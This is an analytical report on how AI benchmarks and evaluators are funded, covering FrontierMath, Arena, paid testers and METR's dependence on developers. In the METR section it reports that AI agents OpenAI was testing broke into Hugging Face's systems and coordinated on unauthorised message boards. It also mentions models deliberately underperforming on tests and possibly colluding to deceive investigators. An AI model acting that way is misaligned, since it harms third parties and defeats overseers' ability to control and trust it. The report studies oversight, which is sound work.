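If a developer has trained on the problems it can see, its model should do better on those than on the held-out ones. A gap can also arise by chance, because one group may happen to contain problems that suit the model. The standard error gives the typical size of such a chance gap:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

Here *p* is the model's overall score, *n*₁ is the number of problems whose answers the developer has, and *n*₂ is the number held out. By the usual 95% standard, a gap is statistically significant only if it exceeds 1.96 times the standard error.

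Under the January 2025 plan for FrontierMath, OpenAI would have the answers to 250 problems and Epoch would withhold the answers to another 50. If a model scored near 25%, the difference between its scores on the two sets would have a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so the gap would have to exceed 13 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, of the problems Epoch has not made public, OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4.

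| Set | Answers seen | Held out | Overall score | Standard error (points) | Gap that stands out (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 250 | 50 | 25% | 6.7 | 13.1 |
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 25% | 6.6 | 12.9 |
| Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro | 237 | 53 | 50% | 7.6 | 14.9 |
| Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 | 20 | 38% | 14.2 | 27.8 |
| Tiers 1–3, split evenly | 145 | 145 | 50% | 5.9 | 11.5 |

On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose answers OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. Cheating would produce a gap in this direction, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. The data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage on the problems whose answers OpenAI had to an advantage of about 25 points.

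On Tier 4 the gap was reversed. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not. Epoch correctly calls this 30-point difference statistically insignificant, even though it is slightly more than the 27.8 in the table. The formula is only an approximation and works poorly with groups this small. An exact test, which counts every way that 18 solved problems could fall among the 48, gives a 7% chance of a split at least as unlikely as this one. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight Tier 4 problems that model solved over two runs were in the held-out set.

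These results make massive cheating unlikely but don't rule out a modest advantage. On Tiers 1 to 3, a true advantage of 15 points would pass the threshold only about half the time. An advantage would have to be about 21 points for Epoch to have an 80% chance of noticing it, and that is larger than most of the differences people argue about when comparing models.

With 237 seen problems and a score of 50%, Epoch would need about 160 held-out problems, roughly 110 more than it has, for a 10-point gap between the two sets to be statistically significant. At $300 to $1,000 each, the additional problems would cost $33,000 to $110,000 in mathematicians' fees. No number of held-out problems could make a 5-point gap significant, because the score on the seen problems is itself uncertain by about 6 points in either direction.

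The audit also made possible another check, which could be more sensitive: counting how often a model's answers match the official answers that were wrong. A model that solves a problem correctly should rarely produce a wrong official answer, since the authors designed the answers to be almost impossible to guess. If a model matched ten of the old wrong answers on problems that OpenAI had, and none of its rivals matched more than one, the most likely explanation would be that the model had been exposed to those answers. The comparison with rivals is needed because a model can make the same natural mistake as the author. Epoch could run this check on any old results for which it kept the models' answers.

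None of these methods would reveal that a developer had used the problems to choose between trial versions of a model. A training method that makes a model better at such mathematics raises its score on both seen and held-out problems. The improvement would be real, but the developer would have achieved it using a measuring tool that its competitors lacked.

OpenAI alone had access to any of FrontierMath's private problems, but that advantage was evidently not decisive. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the corrected Tier 4. The difference is about five problems, and it doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have done without OpenAI's access.

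### When private questions make a score less useful

Another problem with a held-out set is that it can test something different from the public questions. Dave and colleagues explored this in a simulation with six AI developers, 51 user groups and 13 benchmarks. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers decided how to spend their budgets, the evaluator published scores, and users chose a model based on those scores and their own experience. For each benchmark, they compared a model's score with how well the model served the users whose needs were closest to what the benchmark tested.

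In simulations where language models made the developers' decisions, moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The simulated private questions weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. For example, the clinical test mainly measured knowledge, but its private version gave more credit for general reasoning, in which the developers had invested heavily, so scores rose while the models served users no better.

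To check this explanation, Dave and colleagues ran a version in which the private questions gave each skill the same weight as the public ones. The stable pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in some runs and narrowed in others.

The simulation cannot show how often this happens in practice. The researchers chose the skills, the users' needs and the direction in which the private questions differed. Starting with a different set of benchmarks changed which gaps widened. They present the results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards.

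A builder could easily end up with a held-out set that differs in subject from the questions it gave the developer. Suppose a builder writes 250 nursing questions with the help of nurses, gives them to the developer, and has little money left for the held-out set. It hires two doctors, who write 50 questions about diagnosis. A low score on those might mean that the developer trained on the nursing questions, or just that its model is worse at diagnosis. Epoch avoided this problem in Tiers 1 to 3 by choosing at random which solutions to withhold.

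### Other ways to take a developer's money

Epoch used a different arrangement for FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. It owns the benchmark and sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that anyone may buy access and that the proceeds help pay the mathematicians. At launch, OpenAI was the only buyer. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, had supported a pilot.

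This design removes much of the worry about leaked answers, because nobody knows the answers yet. A buyer could run the verifier thousands of times while improving its model, but any valid solution this produced would still be a new mathematical result. The solution would be weaker evidence of which developer has the better model, since if a company solved a problem by spending $1 million on attempts, a rival might have solved it for the same money. Epoch reports which problems AI has solved and does not give each model a percentage score.

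The approach works only in subjects where a computer can check a solution that no person has found. Even within mathematics, it works better for questions that ask for a specific object, such as a number or a graph, than for those that ask for a general proof. Epoch roughly guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. A test of legal advice or patient care could not work this way, though its builder could still keep ownership and sell access.

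Developers can also ask outsiders to propose what to test. In July 2024, Anthropic announced that it would fund third-party evaluations. It invited proposals for tests of dangerous abilities, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, for better measures of general capability and safety, and for tools that make evaluations easier to build. This resembles a grant call, except that the funder's own models are among those to be tested. Epoch's client list includes a small pilot for a new benchmark that Anthropic paid for in 2024. The entry doesn't name the benchmark or link it to this initiative, so it is weak evidence of what the initiative produced.

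### Terms to settle before signing

A benchmark builder has the most bargaining power before it delivers anything, and several of FrontierMath's difficulties came from issues the parties postponed. The held-out set is the clearest example. The builder should set its size with the formula above, draw it at random from the finished questions, and secure it before the client receives the rest. It should withhold the questions as well as the answers. Epoch did this in Tier 4, but in Tiers 1 to 3 OpenAI had the text of every held-out problem and could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve them.

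The contract should also require disclosure of the client's name and the access terms, in writing to contributors before they start work and to the public when the benchmark first appears. A client may have a legitimate reason to hide an unreleased product, but it can still disclose that it paid for the benchmark. If a client insists on approving the announcement, the benchmark's builder can ask for a date after which it may publish without approval.

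The builder and client should list the client's permitted uses in writing, addressing separately whether the client may train on the questions, write similar questions for training, or use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model. A client may reasonably want a benchmark for these purposes, and a builder can sell it one. Both should then describe it as a development tool, and only results on the held-out set should count as evidence of how good the client's models are.

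The contract can require the client to state the model version, the computing power, the number of attempts and who ran the test whenever it publicly announces a score. It can also give the builder a week before the announcement to run the held-out set under the same conditions. A client may refuse this delay because developers often finish models shortly before release. If it does, the announcement should say that the builder has not confirmed the score. Either rule would have made the o3 result much easier to interpret in December 2024.

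Ownership affects who can check the benchmark later. Because OpenAI owns the original problems, Epoch would need its written permission to show them to a government tester or a university group looking for errors. The simplest solution is for the builder to keep ownership and license the questions to the client. A client that insists on owning them could agree in advance to let named outsiders, such as AISI, inspect them.

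Finally, the budget should include an audit, as it should for a bounty. Otherwise the builder may have to go back to the client two years later and ask it to pay for finding mistakes, when it may already have advertised its scores. The builder, not the client, should decide which corrections to make.

A small organisation will rarely get a large developer to agree to all of these terms. Disclosure should be the last one it gives up, because readers who know that the client owned the questions and had the answers can decide for themselves to give the score less weight.

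## Selling tests and rankings to the companies being ranked

Besides commissioning benchmarks, developers hire outsiders to test particular models, and they buy services from a company that publicly ranks their models against their competitors'. In both businesses, the customer sees the results before deciding whether to buy again.

### Hiring a tester before release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside testers. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for accuracy and confidential information before approving them.

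OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. One requires a tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The same excerpt treats an unreleased model's outputs as confidential, along with anything the tester produced by using the model. If a tester examines an early version in June and OpenAI fixes some of the problems and releases a later version in July, the tester still needs permission to publish the June results because they concern a version that was never released. Another excerpt makes the contract's terms confidential, which could stop a tester from telling readers what it agreed to.

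A third, more generous excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on the public version of a model without approval, and it lifts most confidentiality after two years. A tester with that clause could repeat a blocked test on the released model, but not on the versions without safeguards that OpenAI gives some testers to measure a model's underlying abilities. OpenAI names three reports that outsiders published after its review, by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular, but does not say how many reports it blocked or changed.

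The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, recommends rigorous methods, relevant expertise, appropriate access and good security. It also calls for "sustainable funding models", but it sets no rule on who should pay or how evaluators should handle conflicts of interest. It usefully distinguishes between outsiders who check the developer's own tests, those who apply their own methods, and those who add expertise to the developer's team. A fee matters least for the last group, because nobody should mistake their work for an independent opinion.

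Some evaluators have written their own rules. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, has a consulting policy in *We are committed to transparency*. The table compares it with *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

| Subject | FAR.AI | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Market rates for developers, where practical | Generally fair market value |
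| Limit on income from developers | 10% of annual revenue | No stated limit |
| Payment that depends on findings | No stated rule | Refuses it |
| Grants or investments from companies it tests | No separate rule | Refuses them |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | No stated rule | Excludes them from that evaluation |
| Publication | Keeps the right to publish insights that aren't confidential | Refuses work that would misrepresent its results |

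FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish. It signs non-disclosure agreements, so it often can't comment on tests of unreleased models. But it won't sign anything that limits what it can say about public ones. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a security flaw, but not to protect a company from competition.

Because of the 10% limit, FAR.AI can lose a client without losing much of its income. The limit also means that each dollar from developers must be matched by at least nine from elsewhere, so fees cannot replace donations. If an evaluator with this rule had $9 million in donations and $1 million in developer fees, and its donations fell by half, it would have to cut its developer work by half too.

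Apollo chose to grow through sales. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. It also started a product business, starting with software that monitors AI coding agents.

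That business creates a conflict that Apollo's earlier norms don't cover. Apollo is offering its products first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents, and it may also test some of these companies' models. It might hesitate to upset a large customer. It might also benefit from alarming results, since a company that learns its agents deceive people has more reason to buy monitoring software. Apollo could address both concerns by disclosing in each evaluation report whether the developer also buys its products.

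### Arena's customers and investors

Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena calls each comparison a battle. It converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives more credit for beating strong opponents. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

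P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

Here *R*_A and *R*_B are the two scores. A model that leads by 100 points should win about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points about 53%.

In September 2025, Arena launched AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results based on its users' feedback. The press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies Arena works with. By December, annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $30 million. Arena's *$100M in eight months* announced that this figure had since passed $100 million. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), the chief executive acknowledges that this income depends on customers' usage and does not recur automatically. A dissatisfied developer could therefore cut its spending quickly.

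HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, up from $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed has invested in Anthropic, so Arena's owners include firms with a stake in some of the companies it ranks.

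Arena describes its platform as "free and independent". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out a single policy for all developers, and anyone can inspect the code that calculates the scores. But the policy doesn't mention paying customers or bar sales staff from decisions about the ranking. Visitors vote without knowing which models they are judging, which limits how much sales staff could help a customer. Arena's staff still decide how often each model appears and when to retire it.

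### What The Leaderboard Illusion found

The most detailed study of Arena's fairness, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), came out before Arena sold anything. It combined several sources covering about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that they had started the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

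Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. To identify the makers, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had built them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 to Google. Another 16 variants on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic labs.

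These counts are approximate because a model's answer about who made it can be wrong. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a major release, so other developers may have tested just as heavily at other times.

Developers did not have to publish the scores of their private variants, so they could test many and release the one that users liked best without disclosing the others. The model that Meta entered publicly caused a separate dispute. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version of Llama 4 that the public could download.

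Singh and colleagues also found that some developers received far more data than others. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every request users send it. Google's models received an estimated 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles. No model from Reka, a small start-up, ever took part in more than 3.3%.

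To find out whether such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena. They then compared each copy with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena's users, and had another AI model judge the responses.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
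| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The copies seem to have learned what Arena's users ask and like without becoming more knowledgeable. Repeated requests may help explain this, since 7.3% of the requests Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

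This experiment suggests how Arena's paid service could affect its rankings even if nobody behaves improperly. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), customers get samples of the feedback data to verify their results. A developer could train its next model on the same samples. Arena also shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests, and its policy mentions no fee for that, so it is unclear how much of an advantage paying customers have.

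Finally, retiring models can distort the rankings. Of the 243 models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A Bradley–Terry score assumes that the conditions of the battles stay the same, but Arena's users change what they ask. Russian requests, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A retired model that is good at Russian does not benefit from this increase. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

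### The advantage of testing 27 variants

If a developer tests 27 equally good variants, their measured scores will still differ because each depends on a limited number of votes. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so a developer that publishes only its highest-scoring variant can expect a score about two standard deviations of measurement noise above the true one.

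For evenly matched models and no ties, the noise in an Arena score is roughly:

*σ* = 347/√*n*

Here *n* is the number of votes for each variant. The table shows how many points too high the best variant would score on average.

| Votes per variant | Noise (*σ*) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11.0 | 6 | 17 | 22 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
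| 10,000 | 3.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 8 |

A 22-point advantage would barely affect how often a model wins, but it can change the ranking, because many models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues showed this by secretly entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way and the gap between the identical models was 17 points. But a developer that can choose which score to publish benefits from this noise, because it can publish the higher one.

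Real variants also differ in quality, and testing helps a developer find the best one. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner will appear about 30 points better than the average variant, but only about 13 of those points will reflect a real difference in quality. Arena regards finding the best model as a benefit to everyone, and customers do benefit if they want the same things as Arena's voters.

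The paper gives inconsistent figures for the advantage. Its summary of findings gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that the 100-point figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Even the smaller figure requires a spread of about 27 points between variants, well over twice the noise from 1,000 votes. Most of that simulated gain would therefore have to come from real differences between the variants rather than luck.

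Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives 14, and some of the difference probably comes from ties, which reduce the noise. Arena was therefore right that testing identical variants could not produce a gain of 100 points, but by its own estimate the practice does raise scores.

The advantage also shrinks after release as new votes arrive. If a variant was chosen based on 1,000 votes and then receives 2,000 new ones, the expected error falls from 22 points to about 7. But newspapers and customers pay most attention to a score on launch day, when the error is largest.

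### Arena's reply and its later rules

Arena denied favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had capacity for, that large companies submitted more models because they built more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. In March 2024 Arena had published rules on testing unreleased models, but it now promised to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

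The two sides disagreed less about data than it first seemed. Arena criticised a figure of 8.8% for open models and said the correct share was 40.9%. The lower figure covered only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' figure for other downloadable models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena defended showing the best models more often, saying this improved the experience for visitors.

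Arena also pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. Willison, a software developer and blogger, found this response disappointing because it missed the main objection, which was that a company could still test dozens of models, release the highest scorer and hide the other scores.

Arena changed several rules after the dispute. The table compares the researchers' recommendations with Arena's May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025) and its current policy.

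| Recommendation | May 2025 policy | Current policy |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Developer gets the results privately | Developer gets the results privately |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| List all retired models | Public list from June 2025 | Public list |
| Show models more evenly | Leading and new models appear more often | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |

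Arena also added a warning label to some scores. In 2025, it marked a score as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. It now marks the score of any model it tested before release as "preliminary", but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label.

Arena now requires a developer that wants its score listed on launch day to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The rule would address much of the confusion over Llama 4.

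Arena no longer promises to release every vote behind its public leaderboard, though it may still do so. In 2025, it promised to share all of them so that outsiders could reproduce the leaderboard. In its April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena promised to share only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform", and the current policy uses the same words.

Arena still hasn't met the most important recommendation, because developers can hide the scores of variants they don't release. Publishing every score might discourage companies from testing early, experimental versions. Arena could instead label each score with the number of variants tested. A reader who saw "best of 27" could use the table above to judge how much luck might have contributed.

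### Does payment change the results?

Medicine has extensive evidence on industry sponsorship. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions, and their conclusions matched their results less often than those of other studies.

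The sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most standard measures of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who gets which treatment), so poor technique did not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship introduces biases that standard quality checks miss. But the review could not separate the effect of payment from other causes. A manufacturer might pay mainly for trials of its most promising drugs, compare its drug with a weak alternative, or leave disappointing trials unpublished.

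Developers could do similar things through their influence over the scope, timing and publication of tests. However, the evidence from medicine is weakest on the question most relevant to AI safety, which is whether sponsored studies report fewer harms. The review had only four papers on this question, and the results did not establish whether sponsorship made a difference.

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to Arena, because companies pay the agencies that publicly grade their bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied what happened when the rating agency Standard & Poor's changed who paid. Until 1974, it charged investors for its corporate bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's already did.

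Before the change, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. Afterwards, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was limited to bonds where the agency had most to gain from higher ratings, such as those with higher expected fees. This makes payment a more likely cause than a general change in the agency's methods. The new ratings were not necessarily less accurate, since the old ones could have been too strict.

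Arena's staff can't favor a paying customer as easily as a rating agency can, because the scores come from strangers' votes and staff can't simply award a higher one. It is easier for an organization paid to test models for dangerous capabilities, since it decides which tools to give the model, how long to keep trying and how to describe a borderline result.

AI tests are also quicker to repeat than drug trials, which may take years, although a second team still needs the model and the test materials. The direction of the bias is harder to predict because a developer wants high scores for coding but low ones for helping with biological weapons, and a cautious safety team may want its tester to find every fault before the public does.

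No published study seems to have tested directly whether payment changes AI evaluators' results. Singh and colleagues could not do so, because the private testing they examined took place about six months before Arena launched its paid service. Fees for that service therefore did not cause the unequal treatment they reported.

Arena's change of business model would allow a study like the one on bond ratings. A researcher could compare each developer's rank on Arena with its rank on another leaderboard, before and after it became an Arena customer. This would require a list of customers and the dates they started paying. To study hired testers, a funder could assign several evaluators to the same public model and have the developer pay a randomly chosen half. Researchers have run a similar experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

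### The case for charging developers

Testing is expensive. If six specialists spend four weeks on a model and each costs $5,000 a week, the labour alone comes to $120,000, and the developer may release another model a few months later. If a charity covers the bill, its donors are paying for part of a company's product testing. FAR.AI charges developers for this reason.

AISI argues that outside evaluations often gain legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test. A fee from the developer weakens that legitimacy. But without the fee, the test may be smaller or not happen at all, and a paid test with disclosed terms can still find a dangerous flaw. An evaluator can also do some unpaid work on public models, where it chooses the questions itself and doesn't need the developer's approval to publish.

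Paying customers may also be more willing to provide access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers early versions of the model and let some of them read its written reasoning, which can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. A contract can require a company to provide such access by set dates, which is more reliable than a favour. But a fee isn't always necessary. METR, which takes no money from the leading developers, also tested GPT-5 before its release.

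Fees can also fund evaluation on a larger scale than donors have. Arena's annualised revenue is about four times the $25 million that Open Philanthropy spent on its 2023 call for agent benchmarks. An evaluator with many customers can keep testing new models long after a project grant would have run out.

This income mainly funds tests that customers want. Arena sells results for fields such as software engineering, law and medicine, where a better model can earn its maker money. A test of whether chatbots help people harass their former partners would probably attract fewer buyers. Fees may also be no more stable than grants. A foundation usually commits its money for a year or more, while Arena's customers can spend less as soon as they need fewer tests. An evaluator that wants to rely on fees should therefore save enough to operate for several months without its largest customer, so that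 it can publish a result that customer dislikes.

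## Dependence on developers when no fee is paid

An evaluator that charges developers nothing still needs access to their models. It also competes with them for staff, and its donors may own shares in those companies. The nonprofit METR is a useful example of how much these ties can matter because it refuses developers' fees and discloses much of what it accepts instead.

### METR's donors

METR lives mainly on donations. METR names foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. It also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It has taken no money from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" from them, which means free use of their models. (Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and bill that use.)

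METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, according to its *Why donate?* page. As recently as 2025, it was open to such gifts as long as they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The page gives no date or reason for the change. One plausible reason is that Anthropic's employees were about to become very rich. Under the old limit, METR could have received almost half its funding from people whose wealth depended on a company it assesses.

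The new rule distinguishes METR from Transluce, which accepts donations from developers' employees. But the rule's wording leaves a gap for pooled funds, such as those of Longview Philanthropy, from which METR accepts money. If an Anthropic engineer gives to a pooled fund and its managers then pick METR, the engineer has neither made nor directed the donation to METR.

### Free use of models

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), which examines a security incident at OpenAI, estimates that METR's team used about $400,000 worth of free credits in six days. A monthly investigation of that size would cost $4.8 million a year at the same prices. METR could perhaps raise that much, but it would have to cut back on other work.

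A developer also controls how fast an evaluator can work. OpenAI first let the team process 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million at METR's request. METR called the increases very helpful, since the records were far too long for three people to read. At the original limit, the last round of analysis could have taken up to ten times as long.

The free credits were for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that relying on the model's analysis would fail if the models were working together to deceive people. METR checked samples by hand but acknowledged that it often had to rely on the AI's analysis. An evaluator with its own computing budget could have repeated part of the work with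 another company's model, if OpenAI had allowed the records to leave its systems.

METR refuses developers' money but accepts their credits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* reports that AVERI, an institute that studies and pilots AI audits, does the same.

### The terms of one investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR worked at OpenAI's offices without payment.

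On 28 July, a day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation needs. The table compares that view, as summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, with what the team got.

| | METR's idea of a full investigation | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |
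| Models | Run every model involved | No use of the main model involved |
| Records | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, plus the agents' messages to each other |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Cause | Trace the behaviour back to training | Out of scope |

OpenAI explained one of these limits by saying that it had shut down the main model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The original plan allowed two days, and the investigators began with about 285 transcripts, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps. The extra records led METR to revise its report substantially. METR had no right to these records, though, and a less cooperative developer could have ended access after the second day.

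The agreement listed seven questions. Six closely resembled ones that METR had proposed. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. METR confirms in its report that the agreement excluded how the behaviour arose during training and how to correct it. The agreement also excluded whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were.

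OpenAI also set the period that the investigation covered. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this period as 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it received date from 7 July or later. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, so the investigation did not cover the early history of the problem.

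OpenAI discussed the training in its own report, published the same day. METR did not see that report in advance and had no mandate to check it. The public therefore has only the developer's account of the issue that matters most for preventing another incident.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed METR to publish thirty verbatim excerpts from the models' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR stated at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but it puts METR's reputation behind a specific claim, which is better than silence about redactions.

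In a footnote, METR wrote that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It acknowledged that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. This is rare direct evidence that dependence on access can affect what an evaluator publishes, even when no fee is paid. METR doesn't list the judgment calls, so readers can't tell whether it only softened some wording or also left out material.

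### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR now has much closer access to Anthropic. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools. Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

METR had 35 staff in August, so about one in six now works inside Anthropic. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would have to reassign those people and would lose their unfinished work. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, but the team depends on it operationally because it needs Anthropic's offices, laptops and permission to do its work.

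Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is hard to dispute, because Anthropic's arrangement with METR is voluntary, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisor. If Anthropic ended the access, METR could still say so and publish what it had learned, which would probably embarrass Anthropic after it promoted the arrangement so publicly.

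A developer could restrict an evaluator's access without the public ever hearing about it, for example by delivering a model three weeks late or turning down a particular test. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which apply to its access, funding and relationships with developers, among other things. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. Developers would be unlikely to share such models without rules like these, but METR could still publish yearly totals of the access it requested, received and was refused without identifying any model.

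### Jobs and friendships

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reports that METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 and still couldn't find enough people. Barnes said METR could raise the money it needed but a shortage of talent was holding it back.

METR can't offer shares, however, and shares in a successful developer can be worth far more than a salary. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Anthropic's workforce at 5,300. About half take part in its share donation programme, and they have pledged an estimated $23 billion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The average pledge is about $8.7 million, or 17 years of METR's top salary, and it covers only the shares they plan to give away. A few early employees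 probably account for much of the total. Still, an evaluator who leaves METR for a developer early enough may become far richer than one who stays.

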